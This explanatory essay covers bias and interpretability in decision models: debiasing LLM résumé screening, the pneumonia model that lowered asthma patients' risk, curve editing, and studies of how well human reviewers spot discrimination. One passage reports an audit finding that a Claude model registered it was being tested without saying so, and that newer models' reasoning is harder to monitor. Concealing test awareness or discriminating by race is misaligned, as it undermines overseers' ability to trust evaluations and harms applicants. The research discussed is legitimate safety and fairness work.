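Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The group averages are (4, 6) and (1, 2), and both numbers normally vary by 1. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), with length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 7.2 and 2.2 along this direction, and their midpoint is 4.7. Two résumés that differ only in the candidate's apparent race have activations (5, 5) and (2, 1). The first lies at 7.0, so the method moves it back by 2.3, to (3.62, 3.16). The second lies at 2.0 and moves forward by 2.7 to the same point, so later layers receive the same activations for both résumés.

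In the realistic tests, the correction brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1 point. It also worked on the résumés with college affiliations, although the researchers had built it from texts that stated race explicitly or signalled it through names. A cruder method, which moves activations to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

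The correction had side effects. The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and average interview rates in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
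| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the removal of bias, but the figures suggest that something else happened too. If Mistral had been interviewing about 45% of Black and 34% of white candidates, and averaged 33% afterwards, it closed the gap by levelling down, turning away more Black candidates without accepting more white ones. Gemma-3 12B's average rose by 13.5 points, more than closing a 12-point gap could account for, so it must have become more lenient towards everyone.

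The correction needs access to a model's activations. Karvonen and Marks could therefore apply it only to the four models in the table, which anyone can download and run. An employer that uses GPT-4o or Claude over the internet can't apply it, although the companies that make those models could. Somebody must also choose which attributes to correct for and supply example texts for each. A correction for race and sex would leave a bias against older or disabled applicants in place.

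### When treating people alike is the mistake

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), by Angelina Wang and three co-authors, argues that a model that can't register race or sex will sometimes give wrong or unfair answers. American draft law applies only to men, so a model that answers as if it also covered women is mistaken. Other differences are moral rather than factual. For example, calling Muslims terrorists does more harm than calling girls terrorists because it draws on a stereotype.

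Wang and her co-authors wrote about 16,000 questions to test whether models distinguish between groups when they should, and only then. Across ten models, they found that this ability was separate from doing well on ordinary bias tests, and that methods for reducing bias could weaken the ability.

The same problem can arise in hiring. Two applicants might both have stopped working for two years, and one might explain that she was being treated for cancer. A model that has lost all information about health would judge both gaps the same way and might reject both applicants. A paired test that changed only the explanation would record equal treatment.

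This argument is hard to use in defense of the preference for Black and female candidates. The same résumé may represent a greater achievement for someone who faced more obstacles, but these résumés contained no information about obstacles. Some of the instructions expressly prohibited such a preference, and American employment law generally does too. The preference is also hard to defend as a policy because nobody chose it, and it came and went with details such as a page of careers text or a request for a sentence of reasoning.

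### Translating internal activity into text

If written reasoning can omit what changed a decision, a reviewer might look at the model's activations instead. In an early attempt, Karvonen and Marks found that models with more internal features related to race or sex seemed to show larger gaps later. Such features also appeared in some layers when the written reasoning mentioned neither race nor sex. They drew no firm conclusion because they had tested few models and could have analysed the data in many ways.

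*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The closer the rebuilt version is to the original, the more information the description carried. These descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they also revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but hadn't mentioned it in its output.

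A reviewer could use such a tool on the Williams and Baker résumés and look for references to race. Finding one wouldn't prove that race affected the decision, because a model may represent a fact without using it. To test whether it did, the reviewer could apply the midpoint correction and see whether the decision changed.

The translations may also be wrong. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the objection that a translator may guess at the text being processed. If "Tamika Williams" appeared at the top of the page, the translator could write "Black woman" without using the activation. The paper tests translators on models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. The translations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, so they probably drew on more than the visible text.

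*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still include false statements. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds training meant to reduce such unsupported claims.

Developers are investing in these methods partly because they expect written reasoning to become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activations, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

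Outside reviewers rarely have access to the activations of commercial models. An employer can test for bias without that access by running paired résumés through the exact prompt it uses for hiring, including the company description and any limit on how many candidates to accept.

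## The pneumonia model whose error doctors found by reading it

Nobody can yet reliably tell why a language model produces a given output. But developers working with a table of patient records can often choose a model simple enough to read in full. In the best-known example, models that predicted deaths from pneumonia contained a mistake that could have killed people with asthma. Researchers noticed it because one of the models was readable.

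Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell the story. In the mid-1990s, an American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a simple weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing.)

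A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In the records, asthma patients did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

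The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but could not tell what other errors the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, in which anyone can find the weight on asthma and change it.

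### Why accuracy tests and audits miss it

Developers test a model on patients it has not seen, but these patients usually come from the same hospitals as the ones it learned from. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a low predicted risk was correct for them, and a model that learned this pattern well would score better than one that missed it. The hospital needed to know their risk without that care, but the records contained only their risk with it. Zhang and Coston later tested language models for the mistake of confusing the two.

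An audit by race and sex might not find the problem either. If asthma is equally common among men and women, the error lowers both groups' scores equally. If it is more common among women, the model will flag fewer women, but the records will also show fewer deaths among them.

Adding asthma to the list of groups would not help much. Suppose 1,000 asthma patients all went to intensive care and 80 died. A model that gives them an average risk of 8% looks perfectly calibrated. Perhaps 250 would have died at home. The auditor of the health-care cost score could compare it with diagnoses and blood tests, but no file records what would have happened to these patients under different care.

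### How an additive model works

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. Each patient had 46 features, including age, sex, asthma and laboratory results, but not race. They fitted a generalized additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + selected pair terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

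probability of death = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

The baseline β₀ reflects the overall death rate. The score is in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so a positive value means the feature raises this patient's risk above average.

A common modern version is the explainable boosting machine, the type of model Amsterdam used for Smart Check. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies these models to genetic sequences, describes how they are fitted. The program divides each feature's range into bins and learns one value per bin, so each curve is a series of steps. It makes a small correction to one feature's curve, moves to the next feature, and cycles through them all many times, without anyone specifying what shape a curve should have.

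Some effects depend on two features together. Cancer, for example, raised the risk most in the youngest patients. After fitting the single-feature curves, the program searches for pairs of features that explain what the curves miss. The pneumonia model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and a reviewer can view each one as a heat map.

This example uses a model with only three features (age, asthma and temperature) and an 82-year-old patient with asthma and a normal temperature. The age value comes from Caruana and colleagues. The asthma value, −0.22 in log odds, comes from a later analysis of the same data, which found 20% lower odds of death with asthma. The temperature value and the redrawn asthma value are invented.

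| | As trained | Asthma set to zero | Asthma redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (10% risk) | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Normal temperature | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Asthma | −0.22 | 0 | +0.22 |
| Total score | −2.27 | −2.05 | −1.83 |
| Probability of death | 9.4% | 11.4% | 13.8% |

If the hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, it sends this patient home under the original model and admits her under both edited versions. Redrawing the curve so that asthma raises her risk is closer to the truth than setting it to zero, which treats her asthma as irrelevant. But a doctor has to estimate the size of the increase, because the data can't supply it.

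Readability cost nothing in accuracy here. These are the AUCs on 4,352 patients whom the researchers had kept out of training:

| Model | Can a person read it? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Additive model, single curves only | Yes | 0.854 |
| Additive model with 10 pairs | Yes | 0.858 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 |

The table leaves out neural networks, but Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, found that additive models predicted about as well as neural networks on the same data. In a second case, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model again matched boosted trees (0.783 against 0.784). But that model had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to check one by one.

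### What the readers had to know

A curve that lowers the predicted risk for asthma patients looks like any other curve. Readers needed causal knowledge that was not in the data to see the danger, because none of the 46 features recorded treatment. They also had to work out that the model would harm asthma patients whom the hospital sent home.

Finally, someone had to judge whether asthma was an acceptable reason for a low score, and that depends on what the score is for. A hospital deciding whom to admit should change the asthma curve, but one forecasting how many pneumonia patients will die under its present practices should keep it, because it makes the forecast more accurate.

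Once they knew the pattern, Caruana and colleagues also became suspicious of two results that the 1990s project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients. Lengerich and colleagues estimated that these reduced the odds of death by 18% and more than 30%, respectively. The likely explanation is early or aggressive treatment, although neither analysis proves it.

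The problem can grow as medicine improves, because the better doctors get at saving the sickest patients, the lower the risk a model will predict for them. Lengerich and colleagues also studied three decades of intensive-care records from one hospital. In the most recent data, patients with moderately raised creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, had a higher risk of death than patients with severely raised creatinine, who were more likely to receive a form of dialysis called continuous renal replacement therapy.

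Their software searches each curve for sudden jumps and for peaks after which the risk falls, so that clinicians know where to look. It would probably not have flagged asthma, because a yes-or-no feature has no peak. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) instead starts from clinicians' expectation that, other things being equal, survival in prostate cancer never improves as the stage gets worse, and uses it to show where accurate models go wrong.

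### Editing the curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, software that lets people flatten, smooth or delete a curve on screen. A physician and three researchers used it on the pneumonia data. They began with age, where the predicted risk dropped sharply after 100. They doubted that centenarians were safer, so they raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. Later they set the asthma effect to zero.

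The age edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004 because the model now wrongly flagged two survivors among the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. An ordinary performance report would show the model getting slightly worse, even though the doctors thought it had become safer. The software also showed that the edit mostly affected women, who live longer, so group comparisons can help people editing a model too.

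People who edit a model openly build their values into it. The physician who edited a second model, which predicted whether children needed treatment for sepsis, preferred false alarms to missed cases and changed the model accordingly. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a prostate-cancer screening model in the opposite direction, because false alarms do more harm there.

People who interpret a curve the same way can also disagree about whether to change it. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model that gave lower scores to applicants with very little debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, because people with little debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway. One explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." Another left the pattern in place, and another wanted to ask finance experts first.

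Correcting one feature can leave the same error in features correlated with it. The pneumonia model also included wheezing, which many people with asthma have. Suppose wheezing lowered the risk score by 0.10, partly because many wheezing patients had asthma and went to intensive care. A patient with both would still get that undeserved reduction after an editor corrected the asthma term.

Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could make this worse. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a correlated feature changes the remaining curves, so the curve for wheezing might absorb more of the asthma effect. It is usually better to keep asthma during training, so that its own curve absorbs most of the effect, and then discard that curve. Adding race to the red-car insurer's model removed the unfairness for the same reason.

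An editor who changes only the single curves could leave the error in the heat map of a pair term. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) corrects a model of ground movement in earthquakes by changing the single curves and then rewriting parts of the pair terms.

Editors can also make a model worse. One of the seven data scientists worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer logs every edit and shows how it affects subgroups, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't stop someone from adding a harmful bias.

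### Readable models and overpriced apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works, as the asthma case might suggest. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

In the first experiment, the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models' predictions almost always agreed after rounding. The two-feature formula was:

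price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula's obvious weakness is that it ignores whether an apartment has enough bedrooms to justify its bathrooms. The researchers therefore invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too much.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula corrected the model's price less than people who could not.

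| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Correction of the mistake when the formula was visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants gave their own price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

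The likely explanation is information overload. People busy with the formula seem to have overlooked the odd apartment, and a plain warning removed the difference. The effect was also modest. Judging from the first experiment's statistics, seeing the formula reduced the average correction by roughly $37,000 on an apartment the model priced at $1.5 million.

These results conflict less with the pneumonia case than they seem to. The participants were laypeople who judged one apartment at a time with the formula in view, while the doctors and researchers knew the subject and examined a whole model before anyone used it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did something similar when they chose their trick apartments by reading the formula and noticing the large value it put on bathrooms. Reading a model seems to help more in finding its general faults than in judging individual cases.

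### How well experts do

Expert review before use is hard too. For *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022), Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues had two senior physicians and the model's developer inspect an explainable boosting machine with 85 terms. It predicted which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving. The review took four hours, or about three minutes a term. At three minutes a term, reviewing the 4,456-term model would take more than 220 hours.

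The reviewers judged 33 terms problematic and removed 18. Among these were five curves for a blood-clotting test that the hospital began measuring differently in 2019, so the old pattern would not hold for new patients. Removing the terms hardly changed the model's performance, which was still similar to that of a black-box model with 1,423 features.

But the reviewers could not interpret 17 of the terms, including all five pairs. They tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence, and relied more on the model when a curve was hard to understand. Hegselmann and colleagues expect other reviewers would have made different decisions.

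The reviewers also looked for health-care disparities and flagged none. This is weak evidence that there were none, because a curve for chloride or body temperature doesn't show whether the model makes more mistakes about women than about men. Comparing error rates would be a better test.

Recent studies of doctors using models on individual cases are more encouraging, but they don't show how much readability itself helps. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of lung cancer, 20 physicians made 200 assessments, first alone and then with a simple model's predictions and explanations of what drove them. When they predicted whether treatment would control the disease, their true positive rate rose from 72% to 87% and their accuracy from 57% to 65%, with slightly more false positives. The physicians saw the predictions and explanations together, so the predictions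 alone may have produced the gains.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) compared three ways of presenting advice on ordering blood before surgery to 63 surgeons and physicians. They accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with a post-hoc list of feature contributions. Greater acceptance helps patients only when the advice is right. A doctor who accepted the pneumonia model's asthma prediction more readily would have sent home more patients who then died.

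## The bar-exam experiment in which reviewers missed discrimination

Extra detail can also make people more likely to accept a model that discriminates. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam, the test American law graduates take to become lawyers, and that everyone else will pass. They showed its predictions to 83 people, along with varying amounts of accurate but uninformative detail. The people who saw the most detail agreed with the model most often, and nobody worked out the model's rule.

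A table of pass rates by race and sex would expose the discrimination that reviewers missed, because the model passes 0% of Black men and 100% of white men. An audit of the kind New York requires would also expose it, since it covers combinations of race and sex. In the pneumonia case, by contrast, people who read a model found an error that group comparisons would have missed.

### Why 93.7% accuracy was poor

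Correll and colleagues used the records of about 20,000 people who took the bar exam between 1991 and 1997. Their model correctly predicted the results of 93.7% of them. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been more accurate, because 94.8% did.

The two predictions differ only for Black men. Passing everyone gives the right answer for each Black man who passed, and the discriminatory model gives the right answer for each Black man who failed. The difference in accuracy is therefore

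94.8% − 93.7% = (Black men who passed − Black men who failed) ÷ all candidates = 1.1%.

Suppose that 948 of 1,000 candidates passed and 52 failed, and that 25 of the candidates were Black men, of whom 18 passed and 7 failed. (The 25, 18 and 7 are invented, but the difference of 11 between the Black men who passed and those who failed is not.) A model that predicts everyone will pass is wrong about 52 candidates. The discriminatory model, which predicts that all the Black men will fail and everyone else will pass, is wrong about the 18 Black men who passed and the 45 other candidates who failed, or 63 in total. Whatever the true numbers, more Black men passed than failed, so the model was wrong about most of the men it predicted would fail.

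### What the participants saw and concluded

Each participant judged whether eight candidates would pass, with the model's prediction in view. Correll and colleagues divided the participants into three groups:

- 28 people saw the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system.
- 27 people also saw statistics on the model's accuracy, including the 93.7%, but not the 94.8% to compare it with.
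- 28 people saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar past candidates.

All the information was correct, but most of it concerned things the model never used, such as grades.

| | Most detail | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% (other two groups) |
| Share of mistakes that came from following the model | 89.3% | 75.3% (other two groups) |
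| Average trust score | 25.3 | 16.8 (least detail) |

In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people who had the least detail raised possible unfairness by race or sex. Fewer people in the other two groups did so. Three participants identified part of what drove the predictions, for instance by naming race together with family income, but no one gave the full rule. One participant wrote, "It's fair in that it has no racial or gender bias."

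Participants also rated the model's fairness and ethics on four seven-point scales, and only the rating for racial fairness differed significantly between the groups. It averaged 3.9 among people given the least detail and 4.8 in both other groups. The ratings for sex bias, bias in general and overall ethics were slightly more favourable with more detail, but those differences could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that detail increased agreement and trust than that it made the model seem ethical.

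The study was also small, and its participants were laypeople asked to predict exam results, not to look for discrimination. They saw one candidate at a time, but the rule is visible only when candidates are compared, because a prediction that one Black man will fail looks like any other prediction of failure.

The experiment's most important limitation is that no reviewer saw feature importances, which are estimates of how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Many explanation tools provide these, and an accurate list for this model would have contained only race and sex. The experiment shows that irrelevant detail can mislead people, but not that explanations do.

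### Displays that include the relevant features

Larger studies suggest that people do notice bias when the display contains evidence of it. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 non-experts various displays of how a model's features affected decisions such as loan approvals. Displays that people understood better made them perceive more bias, and so trust the model less. More information reduced trust here but increased it in the bar-exam study, probably because the information here was relevant.

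But people who perceive more bias don't necessarily detect it more accurately. Stating each feature's effect explicitly improved people's accuracy by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Kaufman and colleagues could also make people perceive less bias and trust the model more by redesigning the display, without changing the model's actual bias.

The choice of explanation method matters too. In a small study in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), people judged how far a hate-speech detector relied on race. Some methods helped them considerably, but methods that work well for software that searches for bias did not always work as well for people.

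### Finding the worst-off group without understanding the metrics

Reviewers can also look at fairness metrics directly. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with FairAware, a dashboard for people without technical training. The dashboard assesses a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in biases by age, sex and language fluency, so they could check participants' answers.

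FairAware calculates four metrics for each group: statistical parity, the impact ratio, and simple versions of individual and counterfactual fairness. The dashboard combines the four into an overall fairness score, and users can adjust each metric's weight.

The participants were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Each chose an attribute and named the group that experienced the most bias, and 42 of the 70 answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). The remaining 14 were wrong, though only four of them named the wrong group.

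The median result on a test of how the metrics and the overall score worked rose from 39.6% before participants used the dashboard to 43.2% afterward. People who did well on this test were no better at finding the worst-off group. That makes sense, because the dashboard shows which groups score lowest, and a user can point to them without knowing what the score measures. Time spent on the task was the strongest predictor of success, but it may partly reflect how careful people were, so making everyone take longer would not necessarily help.

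Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. Those who already knew about fairness metrics felt much more confident but did hardly any better on the test. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. Seven people named a graph of relationships between attributes as the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two had used it for its intended task.

Being able to find the lowest score does not prepare someone to decide which metric should count most or whether a gap is acceptable. As an example of a dangerous misunderstanding, Verheyden and colleagues describe a person who takes a high impact ratio as a sign of fairness. By their own definition, a high ratio is a sign of fairness, so the example seems to be reversed. The apparent mistake supports their point that these numbers are easy to confuse. They recommend putting short questions inside such tools,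 such as whether the overall score would rise or fall if one metric got worse.

### Bias warnings in parole decisions

Another study showed people information about bias as they made decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 American laypeople decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose criminal histories came from ProPublica's Broward County data. The researchers added photographs of faces and copied each history across races and sexes, so that Black and white candidates had the same base rate of reoffending, as did men and women.

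Every participant made decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart, in varying order. The chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was, which racial group the bias harmed, and how much each feature contributed to it.

The experiment didn't use an AI. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and a random-number generator produced the charts. This gave Daish and colleagues full control over what participants saw, but it means the study can't show whether an accurate explanation helps people correct a biased model.

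The researchers measured the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy in judging Black candidates and white candidates, and did the same for men and women. The last row of the table is a separate calculation of the average difference expected from people who treat both groups exactly alike and are right 60% of the time.

| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
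|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected by chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but nearly all of the fall in these gaps could come from the larger number of decisions. In the first condition, each participant judged four Black and four white candidates, so one mistake changed the gap by 25 points. In the third condition, each participant judged 16 of each, so one mistake changed it by about 6 points. A fair person's results will therefore look more even in the third condition. The gap by sex fell about as much as the gap by race, even though the charts concerned only race.

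The problem is worse for false positive rates. The average racial gap fell from 39.6 to 17.0 points, but the 39.6 came from comparing only two Black with two white candidates per participant. Daish and colleagues reported that the differing numbers of decisions had no significant effect in a simulation they ran beforehand. That result is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table.

They also report that participants' decisions to deny parole became more accurate. The share of denied candidates who had reoffended rose from 45% when participants worked alone to 63% with the charts. The 45% is odd because half the candidates in each condition had reoffended, so anyone who was right more than half the time overall must have been right in more than half of their denials. Overall accuracy was 60%, which suggests that participants who denied parole to very few people distorted the 45% average.

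Participants followed the recommendations slightly less often with the charts (57% of the time, compared with 59% without them), but the difference was not significant. They also found the version with charts harder to use. When asked about the charts, they correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60%. A fairer test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition, use a real biased model, and check whether people overrule it mainly when it is wrong.

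### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Even an attentive reviewer will go wrong if the explanation doesn't match the model. How well a post-hoc explanation matches the model is called fidelity. It is often measured as the share of people for whom a simple stand-in model gives the same answer as the real one. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four explanation methods on data about income, intensive care, reoffending and the bar exam, and found that fidelity can differ between groups.

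The largest gap was in bar-exam data from the same source that Correll and colleagues used. The researchers explained a neural network with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one person at a time. For the worst-served racial group, fidelity was 21.4 percentage points below the average. Most of the other gaps were much smaller, and some were close to zero. The smallest group did not always have the worst explanations.

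Such gaps can make a model look fairer or less fair than it is. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 20 points. Its stand-in approves 55% of A and 50% of B, a gap of only 5 points. The stand-in approves 5 points too few in A and 10 points too many in B, and the difference between these errors, 15 points, is exactly how much of the real gap it hides. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this always holds:

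gap in the explanation − gap in the model = average error in A − average error in B,

where each error is the stand-in's answer minus the model's. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, so a reviewer needs to know the direction of the errors as well as how often they occur.

Explanations from LIME and SHAP, another popular method, generally had larger fidelity gaps when they used fewer features. Training the stand-in to do better on its hardest cases narrowed some of the gaps but did not eliminate them. Debiasing the underlying model also helped in most cases, though in the bar-exam data the model achieved nearly equal pass rates by predicting that more than 99% of candidates would pass.

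Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. As the gap in explanation fidelity between men and women grew, so did the gap in how accurately the officer judged them. The researchers estimated that, among 60,000 law school applicants a year, the difference could produce over 200 wrong decisions. But they based the officer's responses to explanations on studies of a different task, so the estimate is only a rough illustration.

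These gaps arise without any intent to deceive, but people can also deliberately make explanations look fairer than the model is. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) concludes from a survey of over 300 publications that post-hoc explanations cannot certify a model's reasoning as fair.

### Whether explanations are evidence of fairness

Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations have any ethical value. Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, argues that people who receive a bad decision want to know whether it was fair, and that the right kind of explanation helps them find out. He wants applicants to be told about a change within their control that would have led to approval, such as paying off $2,000 of debt, and to have it confirmed that changing something irrelevant, such as their sex, would have made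 no difference. Both requirements rest on the principle that unequal treatment is justified only by things people could plausibly control.

An applicant may learn from a list of feature importances that her income accounted for 30% of the decision to reject her, but she won't learn what income would have been enough, or whether a man with the same income would have got the loan.

The bar-exam model would fail both of Leben's tests for any Black man. Better grades would not change the model's prediction for him, but a different race or sex would. Telling the participants this in one sentence would have helped them more than all the charts did.

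Leben's tests are harder to apply when a model's discrimination is less blatant. Changing the race recorded in a file leaves the person's neighbourhood and schooling unchanged, and some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to imagine changing only someone's race. Leben replies that the tester is really changing the features that best predict race, so the result is evidence about discrimination rather than proof.

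Control is also an awkward standard outside lending. Patients can't control whether they have asthma, but a hospital should still consider it. Leben mentions relevance to the task as an alternative, which seems better suited to medicine.

Decisions can also be explained fairly to individuals even when there are large gaps between groups. Leben cites 2019 figures that put median family wealth at about $24,000 for Black Americans and $188,000 for white Americans. A lender that judged everyone by wealth would approve white applicants far more often. It could still truthfully tell every rejected applicant that greater wealth would have changed the decision and a different race would not.

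Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value. If someone can check a model's answer independently, the explanation adds nothing. When a model classifies a mole as cancerous, for example, a doctor can take a biopsy. If nobody can check the answer, as when a model picks the best job candidate, people need to evaluate the reasons themselves, and a post-hoc explanation is only a guess at them. Robbins compares it to asking an outside committee why a hiring committee chose someone, without letting the two committees speak to each other.

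He also doubts that explanations can rule out discrimination by proxy, because a reviewer looking for known proxies will miss a combination of features that no human would recognise as a proxy. Like Rudin, he advises avoiding black-box models wherever people need to understand the reasons for a decision.

Robbins's argument about checking answers is less convincing. The pneumonia model's prediction about asthma matched the records but was still dangerous. Robbins sets aside readable models like the one that revealed this error, but the example shows that people sometimes need to see the reason behind a correct answer. A biopsy also catches only false alarms, because a doctor who trusts the model may never test a mole it classifies as harmless.

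His comparison with the two committees works well against lists of estimated reasons but less well against Leben's tests, because a tester can change an applicant's sex and rerun the model, as in the paired résumé experiments. A changed decision is real evidence of discrimination, but if the decision stays the same, Robbins is right that other proxies may remain. Explanations of this kind are therefore better at exposing discrimination than at showing that a model is fair.

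Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, take a position between the two and illustrate it with two invented rejections. In one, a hiring tool gives an applicant's attendance at an all-female college as a reason. The connection with sex is obvious, and the applicant could use the explanation to start a discrimination claim under European law. The company would then have to show that its tool was lawful. Robbins overlooks this ethical use for explanations.

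In the other case, a bank mentions that the applicant has no real estate loan. That looks neutral unless the reader knows that women have historically owned less property than men. The feature may also predict repayment accurately and be legal to use. Fahimi and colleagues regard this as a sign of inequality in society, which changing the model would not fix. In both cases the explanation is useful only to a reader who knows how to interpret it.

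### Testing the reviewers

An organisation that presents human review as evidence that its model is ethical should therefore know how often its reviewers notice a fault. Job titles are a poor guide to this, since FairAware's human resources employees did no better than job seekers. Familiarity with metrics mainly made people more confident. The pneumonia researchers noticed the fault in their model because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. Reviewers need similar knowledge of how the records were produced and which ordinary-looking features track race, sex or disability. It also seems sensible to have several people review the model separately, since experts can disagree.

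Reviewers should see the whole model if it is simple enough to read. Otherwise, the most useful material would include:

- results for each group and for combinations of groups, including the number of people in each;
- the model's accuracy next to that of a trivial rule, such as passing everyone;
- pairs of cases that differ only in one attribute, with the model's decision on each;
- the fidelity of any post-hoc explanation, measured separately for each group.

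The bar-exam participants had none of these. The first, third or fourth would probably have exposed the rule or at least raised suspicion, and the second would have shown that the model was useless.

An organisation can measure how often reviewers detect discrimination by giving them some models it has deliberately made discriminatory and some it believes are sound, without saying which are which, and counting how many of each they object to. It needs the sound models because reviewers who object to everything would catch every discriminatory one. Correll and colleagues did not include a fair model, so it is unclear how many of the 12 people who raised concerns about race or sex would have raised them about a fair one too.

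The more discriminatory models reviewers catch, the more reliable their approval is. Suppose 20 of every 100 models discriminate and reviewers approve all the others. If they catch 40% of the discriminatory models, they will approve 92 models, of which 12 (13%) discriminate. If they catch 90%, they will approve 82, of which 2 (about 2%) discriminate.

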